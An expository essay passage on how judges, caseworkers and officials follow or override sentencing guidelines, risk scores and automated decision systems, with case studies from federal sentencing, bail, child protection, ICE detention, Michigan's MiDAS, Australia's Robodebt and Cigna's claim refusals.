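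Crack is powder cocaine cooked with baking soda, and the cooking removes little weight. A supplier's 500 grams of powder makes about 445 grams of crack, enough for 89 street dealers to carry 5 grams each. Each dealer faced the same five-year minimum sentence as the supplier. About 85 percent of crack defendants were Black, so the 100-to-1 ratio between the powder and crack thresholds also produced a large racial difference in sentences without any judge treating two people differently.

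In 1995 the Commission reported that the evidence did not justify so large a ratio, and voted to use the same weights for both drugs in the guidelines. Congress passed a law to block the change, and President Clinton signed it. The Commission, as rule supervisor, lacked the power to correct the ratio itself, so it asked for a smaller one in 1997, 2002 and 2007. In 2007 it also lowered the ranges for crack slightly.

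Derrick Kimbrough pleaded guilty in Virginia to dealing in 56 grams of crack and some powder cocaine, and to having a gun. His range was 228 to 270 months. If all of the cocaine had been powder, the range would have been 97 to 106 months. The judge thought the crack range far too high and gave him 180 months, the shortest sentence the statutes allowed. An appeal court ruled that a judge could not vary from the range merely because he disagreed with the crack-to-powder ratio. The Supreme Court, on the same day it decided *Gall*, held that a judge could. It pointed out that the Commission had copied the ratio from the statute rather than basing it on its own study of past sentences.

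Meehl defended overriding a formula when a case had an unusual fact, like the broken leg in his example. Nothing about Kimbrough's case was unusual, and the judge objected to the rule in every case like his. The Supreme Court's decision let judges act on the criticism the Commission had been making to Congress for twelve years, but only if they agreed with it, and only down to the statutory minimum. As a result, a crack dealer's sentence now depended partly on his judge's opinion of the ratio.

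In August 2010, the Fair Sentencing Act raised the amounts of crack that triggered the five- and ten-year minimums to 28 and 280 grams, which made the ratio of powder to crack about 18 to 1. The Act did not apply to people already serving sentences under the old minimums until Congress made it retroactive in 2018, 23 years after the Commission's first report.

### Differences between judges

Restoring discretion was bound to make judges differ more in their sentencing, and the early evidence suggested a large change. Scott, a law professor at Indiana University, compared judges in the federal court in Massachusetts and found that the judge's effect on the sentence more than doubled after *Booker*, *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, according to a summary in *Federal Sentencing after Booker on SCOTUS Blog* (2010). One district could be unusual, but *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in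 an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2014), the first national study, covered almost 400,000 defendants. It relied on the random assignment of cases, as the 26-city study of the 1987 change had, and showed that the gaps between judges in the same court had doubled since the guidelines became advisory.

To do this, Yang needed to know which judge had imposed each sentence, but the Commission's public files leave that out. Yang used data from the Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse, a research group at Syracuse University that had compiled the records of more than 800 judges. A public audit of individual judges therefore depended on an outside group to identify them.

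The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019) later compared judges within 30 cities from 2005 to 2017. It measured how far each judge's sentences were, on average, from the minimum of the guideline range, and compared this with the city's average. If a city's judges average 20 percent below the minimum and one judge averages 5 percent below it, that judge is 15 percentage points harsher than the city average. Differences between judges grew in a majority of the cities, and they continued to grow after *Gall* and *Kimbrough*. Because the study starts in 2005, it has no baseline from the years when the guidelines were binding.

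Three studies using different data found an increase, so it is fairly well established. It is less clear whether the increase was bad. Suppose two judges used to give every small crack dealer 120 months, and one of them starts giving 80 because he rejects the ratio. The gap between them grows from zero to 40 months, but only because half the dealers now get a sentence that the Commission itself would consider fairer. The statistics would look the same if he had been lenient for no good reason.

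Baron-Evans and Stith argue that the advisory system was "working properly for the first time". Baron-Evans worked for the federal defenders, who had an interest in shorter sentences, but many judges agreed with her. In a 2010 Commission survey, 75 percent of trial judges said advisory guidelines served the purposes of sentencing best, and only 3 percent chose the old binding ones. Judges might be expected to like having more power, but only 8 percent wanted to go back to having no guidelines at all.

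### The dispute over race

In its *Booker Report 2012* (2012), the U.S. Sentencing Commission estimated that after *Gall*, Black men received sentences nearly 20 percent longer than white men in similar cases. This estimate caused the most alarm, and the gap was wider than the Commission had found under the PROTECT Act. *Free at Last?* (Yang, 2015) estimated a smaller change. After *Booker*, the gap between Black and comparable white defendants grew by about two months in prison, or 4 percent of the average sentence. In an earlier version of the paper, Yang wrote that this almost doubled the racial gap, and found that disparities appeared after appeal courts became more deferential.

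Judges appointed after *Booker* showed larger racial disparities in their sentencing than judges who had served under the binding guidelines. Yang suggests that the longer-serving judges kept to the grid out of habit. If so, results from the first few years after a rule becomes optional may be too reassuring, because the people applying it learned the job when it was compulsory.

Baron-Evans and Stith rejected the claim that judges' use of discretion was biased. They objected that the Commission's analysis lacked data on some legally relevant facts about defendants and omitted others, and that other methods produced different results. They thought greater discretion had reduced the racial disparity built into the guidelines, such as those for crack, and that mandatory minimum sentences were now the main cause of the remaining disparity.

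That last point exposes a weakness in any study that begins at the sentencing hearing. Suppose a Black dealer and a white dealer sold the same amount of drugs, but the prosecutor charges only the Black dealer with a crime that carries a ten-year minimum. The judge gives each the shortest sentence that seems lawful and fair, which is 120 months for the Black dealer and 70 for the white dealer. An analyst who allows for mandatory minimums will correctly conclude that the judge treated the two alike, but will miss the 50-month difference that came from the charge. Yang found that prosecutors responded to *Booker* by bringing such charges against Black defendants, so judges and prosecutors may both have contributed to the racial gap in sentences.

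Other researchers followed cases from arrest to sentence and found no evidence that *Booker* had increased racial disparity. They looked for a sudden break at the time of the decision, which separates its effect from slower trends in crime and charging. This tests the immediate effect better than comparing averages over several years, but it could easily miss a gradual change as new judges replaced old ones, which is the pattern Yang describes. The evidence that judges' sentences began to differ more from one another is therefore stronger than the evidence that *Booker* increased racial disparity.

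### Wrong ranges that nobody noticed

People who argue about overrides assume that the range was calculated correctly. Saul Molina-Martinez pleaded guilty to being in the United States illegally after a deportation. The probation officer counted several of his old burglary sentences separately, although the guidelines treat sentences imposed on the same day as one unless an arrest came between the crimes. The error put him in the highest criminal history category, with a range of 77 to 96 months instead of 70 to 87.

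The prosecutor, the defence lawyer and the judge all missed this, and the judge sentenced Molina-Martinez to 77 months. On appeal, his lawyer told the court there was nothing worth arguing. Molina-Martinez then found the error himself and pointed it out.

The defendant had not objected at sentencing, so he had to show that the mistake had probably affected his sentence. The appeal court ruled that he had not shown this, because 77 months was also within the correct range. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2016. It reasoned that judges start from the range and that sentences tend to move with it, so a wrong range is usually enough to show a reasonable probability of a different sentence. Sentencing data support this. Most within-range sentences are at the bottom of the range, and a judge who chose the lowest figure in a range starting at 77 months might well have chosen 70 if the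 range had started there.

Florencio Rosales-Mireles's case involved the same two ranges, because a probation officer had counted one conviction twice. He received 78 months, and again nobody objected until the appeal. This time the appeal court accepted that the error had probably affected the sentence, but it refused to correct it because the result did not shock the conscience. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that courts should ordinarily correct such errors, since a new sentencing hearing is a small burden compared with needless months in prison. Two justices dissented, partly because they thought the ruling would give defendants less reason to object at the proper time.

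In both cases the facts were in the file, and at least four people could have checked the addition. No one knows how many similar mistakes go uncorrected, because many defendants give up the right to appeal when they plead guilty, and a sentence inside the wrong range appears in the Commission's data as ordinary compliance.

Even careful people could get different answers. Appeal courts disagreed about whether a traffic stop counted as an arrest under the rule that Molina-Martinez's probation officer had misapplied, and about whether a robber who held someone at gunpoint had "physically restrained" the victim, which added two levels. Those two levels would have raised the range for the invented bank robber who pleaded guilty from 57–71 months to 70–87. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2025) settled both questions in amendments that took effect that November. Under them, a traffic stop is not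 an arrest for this purpose, and pointing a gun is not enough to count as physical restraint.

### The end of departures, and the changes of 2026

In the same set of amendments, the Commission removed most of the manual's grounds for departing from the sentencing range. Judges had been supposed to calculate the range, consider those grounds, and then consider the wider statute. In 2012 the Commission had wanted Congress to write all three steps into law, but it now deleted the second. Reductions for helping prosecutors and for fast-track pleas survive in other forms.

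By then judges hardly used the other departures. In fiscal 2025 they went below the range on their own initiative through a departure in 933 cases and through a variance in 11,349. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, a 2008 Supreme Court ruling hastened the shift to variances by allowing judges to vary without first telling the parties their grounds, as they had to before a departure. That notice rule now covers very little, so a defendant may have no warning of an unexpected argument for a longer sentence.

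Judges kept their full power to leave the range. The Commission moved the deleted grounds to an appendix and said that courts could still consider the same facts. The change also removed a contradiction that the essay on *Booker*'s first twenty years had criticized: the manual told judges to consider most personal characteristics only in exceptional cases, but the statute required them to do so in every case. A variance for the defendant's "history and characteristics" may give the rule supervisor much less information about which guideline needs repair than a departure did, because a departure tied the judge's objection to a particular provision of the manual.

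The 2026 amendments addressed an error that builds up gradually through inflation. The sentence for fraud depends largely on a table of dollar losses, and a fixed table becomes harsher every year because inflation makes the same number of dollars represent a smaller real loss. The law firm Steptoe (2026) describes the new figures as the table's first inflation adjustment in more than a decade. Under the old figures, a loss above $550,000 added 14 offence levels. Law360's *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda* reports that the new threshold is $750,000. The Commission did not adopt a proposal to eliminate half of the table's 16 tiers.

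The U.S. Sentencing Commission sent the amendments to Congress on 30 April, to take effect on 1 November unless Congress acted to stop them (*Federal Register Notice*, 2026). For someone with one minor earlier conviction who is convicted at trial of a $600,000 fraud, the new table lowers the range from 37–46 months to 30–37, leaving other adjustments aside. Inflation had been eroding the reason for the higher range for years, but judges and probation officers who applied the old table correctly still arrived at it.

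## Risk scores for judges and caseworkers: when people override and with what result

A risk score predicts, for example, whether someone will miss a court date or be arrested again. If the person goes free, researchers can later check whether the prediction was right. They can therefore measure whether judges' overrides improve on the score, which banks' records rarely allowed them to do for loan officers. A sentencing range makes no prediction, so later events cannot show whether a judge was right to depart from it.

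### From the parole board to the courtroom

The federal Board of Parole began testing such a score in 1972. Examiners gave each prisoner up to 11 points for nine facts, including earlier convictions, drug dependence and employment, with more points indicating a lower risk. A table then gave a range of months to serve, based on the score and the seriousness of the crime. Examiners could go outside the range but had to give written reasons. The system's designers based the ranges largely on the board's past decisions, so the table made existing practice more consistent but did not establish that it was right.

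When the federal sentencing grid replaced parole in 1987, it left out age, which the parole score had included. The U.S. Sentencing Commission found in 2005 that the parole score predicted new crimes better than the grid's columns for criminal record.

By 2019, 28 states used risk scores at sentencing and at least seven more did so in some counties, according to *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019). Many courts also use them to decide who should stay in jail before trial. Almost all the tools are weighted checklists that add up points, like a lender's scorecard.

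### A score with secret workings

Wisconsin prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the background report for the sentencing judge included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates risk from one to ten using a person's criminal file and an interview. Loomis rated high on all three of the tool's scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone went to prison or for how long, but the prosecutor cited them in arguing about the sentence, and the judge gave them as one reason for ruling out probation. Loomis received six years in prison, followed by five under supervision.

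The company that made COMPAS kept its formula secret. An expert testified that the judge did not know whether the tool compared Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of a calculation he wasn't allowed to see.

The court upheld the sentence because the trial judge had other reasons for it and had said it would have been the same without the scores. But the judge may not have been able to tell if the scores had influenced the sentence, and if they had not, the judge did not need them.

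As a safeguard, the court required the scores to come with warnings, ProPublica reported. These said that the formula was secret, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised concerns about race. Because such warnings apply equally to every score, they do not help a judge work out which scores are wrong. Saul Molina-Martinez could find the mistake in his sentencing range because the federal guidelines are public. Loomis could check the answers that went into COMPAS, but not how the tool used them to calculate his score.

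The secrecy may not have made the predictions much more accurate either. Stevenson and Doleac cite research in which tools using only two facts about a person predicted as well as COMPAS, which can use 136.

Judges may not understand a risk formula even when it is public. Virginia publishes its formula, but in a survey that the Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) cites, only 29 percent of the state's judges were "very familiar" with the tool they used, and 22 percent were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it.

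### Kentucky judges return to their habits

Much of the enthusiasm for risk scores came from simulations. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues trained an algorithm on bail cases in New York City. They estimated that jailing defendants in order of predicted risk could cut missed court dates, their main measure of crime, by up to about 25 percent without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to about 42 percent without increasing missed court dates. But the simulation replaced judges with the algorithm, while real courts gave judges the scores and let them decide.

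From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score and to release most low- and moderate-risk defendants without demanding money, unless they gave a reason for doing otherwise. The Intercept (2020) reports that Megan Stevenson, a law professor, found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months, with a larger effect among low- and moderate-risk defendants. By the start of 2016, more than half of the gain had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. She also found that the total number of people released before trial had risen only slightly, because many of those who had to post bail had been able to pay it.

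Judges get one-sided feedback: they may be blamed if someone they release commits a serious crime, but they will probably never hear about it if they detain someone unnecessarily. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, investigated whether official advice to release people changes how judges weigh these risks. Kentucky's judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. McKay (2025), describing the study in *Who decides*, points out that this happened even where the predictions had not changed. Albright attributes the increase to recommendations reducing judges' liability for mistakes.

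How often judges agree with a score is harder to interpret when the score also lets them avoid some of the blame for a decision. Some judges who followed a recommendation to release a defendant may have already favored release but been unwilling to take all the blame for it.

### Virginia judges and young offenders

Virginia set out to keep a quarter of its nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison, to make room for violent offenders serving longer terms. Its sentencing commission studied 1,500 past offenders and built a score to predict who would be convicted of another felony within three years. From July 2002, courts across the state used the score when the guidelines called for jail or prison for a drug, theft or fraud offence. If the score fell below a cutoff, a ticked box on the front page of the guidelines worksheet recommended an alternative punishment, but the judge could ignore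 the recommendation.

Stevenson and Doleac compared people just on either side of the cutoff, as Keys and colleagues had compared mortgages around a credit score of 620. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The recommendation therefore affected sentencing, but judges still incarcerated more than half of the people who received it.

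Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect by comparing eligible offenders before and after 2002, using ineligible offenders to account for other changes. Judges shifted jail and prison time from low-scoring to high-scoring people, and the total stayed the same. If this had concentrated prison on the people most likely to reoffend, crime should have fallen, but they found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

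Age explains part of this result. Young people reoffend more, so they get high risk scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. With the score in use, the chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points for younger offenders relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 15 points. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences.

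A judge who spares a 19-year-old with a high risk score may agree that he is likely to reoffend but think he deserves less punishment than a man of 40. Comparing the score with later convictions can show how much additional crime resulted from the leniency, but not that the judge was wrong.

Judges also used their discretion in less defensible ways. In the 2019 version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the score had widened racial gaps in sentencing statewide. But the gaps grew in the courts that responded most to the score, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient with white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same high scores.

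Virginia's separate score for sex offenders could only lengthen the recommended sentence, but average sentences for rape became shorter after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from political criticism when they wanted to be lenient, much as Albright suggests for bail.

Other judges hardly use the scores, or use them selectively. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) found from interviews that judges in Pennsylvania mostly ignored a new sentencing tool. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), which draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, reports that judges brought up risk scores in pretrial hearings when the scores helped to justify a harsher decision. Counting how often such judges agreed with the score would overstate its influence on them.

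### The few judges who improve on the score

Bail is a better test of judges' predictions than sentencing because its legal purpose is narrower. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The law there required judges to release most people while minimising missed court dates and new arrests, and did not let them consider guilt or punishment.

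The city's tool recommended detention for about 16 percent of defendants and release for the rest. Judges overrode 54 percent of the detention recommendations and 12 percent of the release recommendations, which came to 18 percent of all recommendations.

A fair comparison between a judge and a risk score has to hold the number of releases constant, because a judge who jails nearly everyone will see very little misconduct. If a judge releases 83 of 100 defendants, they should be compared with the 83 who have the lowest scores. But the judge will have detained some of those low-scoring defendants, and nobody can observe what they would have done if released.

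Angelova and colleagues got around this by comparing judges, who received cases more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so the misconduct rate among the people they released is close to what it would be if everyone in that group were released. For a range of scores, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those released, then extended the line to the point where a judge would release everybody.

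On average, the rate of misconduct (missed court dates or arrests) among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the tool had chosen the same number of people to release. About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges did no better than if they had picked people at random.

These shares depend on extending the lines correctly. If the researchers had assumed only the best or the worst about every detained person, the share of judges doing worse than the tool could have been anywhere from 0 to 98 percent. Their results held up when they drew the lines in several other ways, and whether they counted missed court dates or new arrests.

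The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on the facts the tool used. Their override rates, experience and politics would not have identified them, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have done better because of how they used facts that the tool left out. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the person could afford bail, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. In their decisions, the weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little.

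Other defendants' cases also influenced weaker judges. When a defendant on pretrial release is arrested for a serious violent crime, that is almost no help in predicting what the next defendant will do. The NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows that after weaker judges heard about such an arrest, their release rates fell by up to about 12 percentage points over the next two work periods, while the better judges' rates barely moved.

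Even with more than three years of records, the estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to reliably identify the best 10 percent, so a court would have difficulty letting only those judges override the tool. It could more easily teach all its judges which facts are worth considering.

Public pressure did not improve how judges used the tool. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing competitive elections became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed during this period.

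### Wrong scores on a child-protection hotline

The tools in all these studies worked as designed, but in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a fault let researchers see what people do when a score is wrong.

Workers on the county's child-protection hotline decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. From August 2016 they saw a score from 1 to 20, which estimated the risk that authorities would later remove a child from home or receive another call about the child. If the predicted risk of removal reached 18 on the same scale, a worker could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval. The live system sometimes recorded zeros in place of the values in a family's file, so workers saw the wrong score, though most of the errors were small. The county disclosed the problem, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared the scores on the screen with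 the correct ones in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Their data cover 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction.

Among calls that showed a score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30 percent of the others. When the correct removal score was at least 18 but the screen showed a score more than 12 points lower, workers were as likely to investigate as when the screen showed the correct score. They were somewhat worse at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all calls the system flagged as needing a supervisor's approval to drop, and 57 percent of those it flagged by mistake.

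The investigators' later decisions support the workers' choices. Among investigated families in the 11 to 15 range, more than half of those whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 percent of the others. Nobody knows how many of the families that workers screened out also needed help.

The workers did use the tool. Before its introduction, they investigated 58 percent of the calls whose correct score would have earned a flag, and afterwards 71 percent. They combined the score with other information, which was often enough to make up for the fault.

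The hotline workers had several advantages over the bail judges. They knew what the caller had reported, and they could look up the family's records directly, which were still correct where the tool had turned facts into zeros. The bail judges usually decided from a short report before a hearing of less than five minutes. That report listed the same facts that the tool had used, so any error in them would probably have reached the judge too. The hotline workers had also learned to assess calls before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well, a reasonable worry given that judges appointed after *Booker* behaved differently from those who had learned on the binding grid.

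The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with a working tool and found that most judges made its decisions worse. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared workers with a faulty tool and used the correct score as the standard, so they did not show that the workers could beat a correct score.

The workers also seem to have compensated for the fault without identifying it. The tool showed them a score but not the facts behind it, so they could not see the zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues think listing those facts might have exposed the fault, but might also have persuaded workers that they no longer needed to open the original records.

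People correct some kinds of error better than others. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland courts, where clerical mistakes sometimes produced the wrong recommended sentence. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent crimes.

People can also override scores more often for some groups than for others. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found little sign that overrides differed by race or neighbourhood poverty. But they cite Albright's earlier study of Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more often, so the racial gap in detention grew.

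### Too many overrides, or too few

The same override rate can be too high in one office and useful in another. Take, as a hypothetical example, a hotline that handles 1,000 calls a month. The score gives the right answer for 800 calls in a normal month, but only 600 in a month when a fault corrupts the data. The table shows how many final decisions are right.

| What the workers do | Normal month | Faulty month |
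|---|---|---|
| Never override | 800 | 600 |
| Override 18% of calls at random | 692 | 564 |
| Reverse half the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones | 820 | 740 |

In a normal month, the workers in the last row and those who choose at random each override 180 calls, or 18 percent. The workers in the last row add 20 right decisions, while those who choose at random lose 108. Overriding is harmful when the score works and the reviewer has no reliable information beyond what the score uses, as seems to have been true of most of the bail judges.

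Overriding a score too rarely does the most harm when the data are wrong. It also does harm when the reviewer knows a decisive fact, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example, or when the law has purposes that the score doesn't reflect, such as mercy for the young.

A manager who studied the better workers only in normal months would see a gain of 20 decisions in 1,000. That might not cover their wages, so replacing them with the score would look sensible. In the faulty month, the gain is 140. Their override rate also rises from 18 to 26 percent, which would give the score's supervisors an early sign of a problem. Workers who never override, or who override at random, provide no such sign.

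This benefit lasts only while workers keep their own access to the facts and enough practice to judge them. Calling it a benefit also assumes that mistakes in both directions are equally serious. If missing a child in danger is much worse than investigating a safe family, an office should accept many unnecessary overrides towards investigation to avoid one wrong refusal to investigate.

### A detention tool that stopped recommending release

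Supervisors can also change a score so that it always supports the answer they want. By 2013, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which detains people facing deportation from the United States, was using a risk tool nationwide. The tool rated how dangerous each person was and how likely to flee, then recommended detention or release, or referred the case to a supervisor. Officers could override it. Reformers had hoped the tool would reduce unnecessary detention.

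ICE changed the tool's rules several times. In 2017 it removed the recommendation to release, as Reuters reported the following year. The tool still rated people's risk, but even for someone with the lowest possible ratings, it could only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. An officer who wanted to release that person could no longer cite a recommendation from the tool, and would have to take the blame if the person disappeared.

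Officers in New York had often detained low-risk people even before the change to the tool. According to government data obtained by the New York Civil Liberties Union, the local office released about 47 percent of people the tool rated low risk from 2013 to June 2017, and about 3 percent from then until September 2019. The change probably does not explain the whole fall, because the new administration had also told the agency to detain more people.

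After 2017, an officer who detained a low-risk person was usually following the recommendation, so ICE's records would show fewer overrides and better compliance. The tool still produced risk ratings, and comparing them with what happened to people provided the evidence against the practice. In 2020 a federal judge in New York ordered the local office to stop detaining nearly everyone and to consider each case individually.

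## Reviewers who sign off automated decisions: benefit penalties and insurance claims, 2013 to 2026

ICE still let its officers override the risk tool but gave them less reason to do so. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency removed the case reviewer altogether and let software decide whether people had committed fraud.

### Fraud findings without a reviewer in Michigan

The software, called MiDAS, cost $47 million. It compared what people had told the agency when claiming benefits with other records, such as the earnings their employers reported, and looked for mismatches. A mismatch can come from an employer's mistake or a badly worded form, but fraud requires intent to deceive, so employees used to investigate before deciding that someone had lied. The Associated Press (2017) describes a 2015 class action in which claimants alleged that the software sent out questions and then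 made its own findings. Claimants complained that the questions often went to online accounts they no longer used, and that failing to reply within ten days could count as fraud.

Michigan had the harshest penalties in the country. Someone accused of taking $3,000 by fraud could owe the $3,000 plus a $12,000 penalty. The state collected by seizing wages and tax refunds, so a false finding brought in money unless the person appealed. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the fund that received the fines grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million in 2016.

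MiDAS made 53,633 fraud findings before August 2015. The agency and the US Department of Labor later rechecked 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 percent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, called the error rate "outrageous" in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) and demanded that the state check the rest.

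The remaining cases turned out less badly. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that officials had reversed 47.5 percent of those they had reviewed that year. The agency's final figures, released that August, showed that MiDAS was wrong in 85 percent of the cases it decided alone, and that 44 percent of the findings were wrong when an employee took some part. That is still a very high error rate for accusations of fraud, and the employees' involvement may not explain the whole difference, because they may have received easier cases.

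Appeals should have alerted the agency much sooner. The state auditor found that judges had upheld fraud in only 8 percent of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so that figure does not measure the error rate for everyone accused, but the agency still needed to explain why it lost the other 92 percent. Many other people missed the deadline to appeal because the agency had not notified them properly.

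Officials let the MiDAS software decide alone for 22 months, until August 2015. Internal records obtained by reporters indicate that the officials should have known about faulty data more than a year before then, according to Government Technology. Claimants, their lawyers and local journalists exposed the problem before the auditor reported on it. Steve Gray, one of the advocates for claimants, became the agency's director in 2019, Bridge Michigan reports. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle the class action. It kept MiDAS but had employees check each fraud finding. As of December 2023, it was still planning to replace the system.

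### Robodebt's average fortnight

Australia pays many benefits fortnightly, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. Before 2015, if tax records suggested that someone had earned more than they had declared, Department of Human Services employees asked that person or their employer for details before calculating a debt. They handled about 20,000 such cases a year.

Robodebt, which began in July 2015, replaced most of that work with a calculation. The department took a person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and recalculated their benefits. At the scheme's peak, it sent about 20,000 letters a week. Anyone who disagreed had to find their payslips, sometimes from as far back as 2010. If they couldn't, the department usually kept the averaged figure.

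Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, people may earn A$200 without losing any of it, and each further dollar of earnings reduces it by 50 cents. A student claims the benefit from July to December while finishing a degree. In January she starts a job and stops claiming. The Australian tax year runs from July to June, so both periods fall in the same tax year.

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
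|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$500 | None |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | A$500 | None |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | A$100 | None |

The department concludes that it overpaid her by A$400 in each of 13 fortnights and demands A$5,200, though she owes nothing. A man who earned A$1,000 a fortnight from July to December, hid it, and had no job or benefit afterwards would owe A$5,200. But averaging would halve his apparent earnings, so the department would ask him for only A$1,950.

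Income averaging works for people whose earnings hardly change. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, an article in The Conversation by Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who reported to the later inquiry, explains that the earnings of many benefit recipients, particularly students, are not that steady. An employee with the student's payslips could have seen the mistake in minutes, without having to make a prediction, as a judge does when trying to improve on a risk score.

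The department raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme 'cruel and crude'*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the department wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people may have owed something, but averaging could not establish how much.

Government lawyers had warned in December 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging did not fit the law. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals set aside averaged debts for the same reason. The government avoided a binding ruling by not appealing, so each decision corrected one debt without changing the rule. Other recipients could not learn from these decisions because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. An outside law firm also advised against averaging in 2018,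 but officials left its advice in draft.

The scheme ended only in November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. By then it had run for more than four years, and almost five had passed since the first legal warning. Recipients, community lawyers and journalists had kept the complaints public while official watchdogs failed to stop the scheme. In 2020 the government agreed to a settlement worth A$1.2 billion, mostly refunds and cancelled debts, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

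The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations. Several would help warnings reach the people who control a rule. The social services department would have to finish a draft legal advice within three months or record why it had not. The tribunal's successor would publish important first-level decisions. Managers would have to review and respond to front-line staff's feedback on a programme.

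### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Michigan and Australia removed employees from the decision. Cigna, an American health insurer, kept doctors involved, but ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that the doctors often only signed off.

Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Cigna's system, PXDX, used a list of the diagnoses the company accepted for each test or treatment. It put claims that did not match the list into batches for refusal. Former Cigna doctors told reporters that they signed these batches without opening patients' files, and one said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

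The company's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to company records. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in that time, which would take about 40 hours at the average rate. Spending five minutes on each would have taken her about five years of full-time work.

The speed also changed which claims were worth refusing. A properly reviewed refusal could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had paid many small bills. Suppose 1,000 people each claim $350 for a test, and a full review costs $300. Refusing all the claims saves the company $50,000 if each gets a full review, but almost $350,000 if a doctor signs the refusals in a batch. Cigna expected about 5 percent of people to appeal. Even if all 50 appeals got a full review and succeeded, the company would still be about $317,000 better off. When officials considered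 adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, they estimated it would produce 17,800 more refusals and save $2.4 million a year.

With few appeals, there was also little information about mistakes. ProPublica later reported that, according to a congressional committee chair, people in Cigna's Medicare plans appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval, and about 80 percent of those appeals succeeded. PXDX covered different claims, but if appeals succeeded at the same rate there, the 50 people who would appeal out of every 1,000 refused would win 40 cases. Nobody would have checked the other 950 refusals, so the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 4 to 99 percent.

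Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, was one of the few who persisted. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had shown he lacked vitamin D. On his first appeal, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency, although he was unlikely to have one without a test. An independent reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test.

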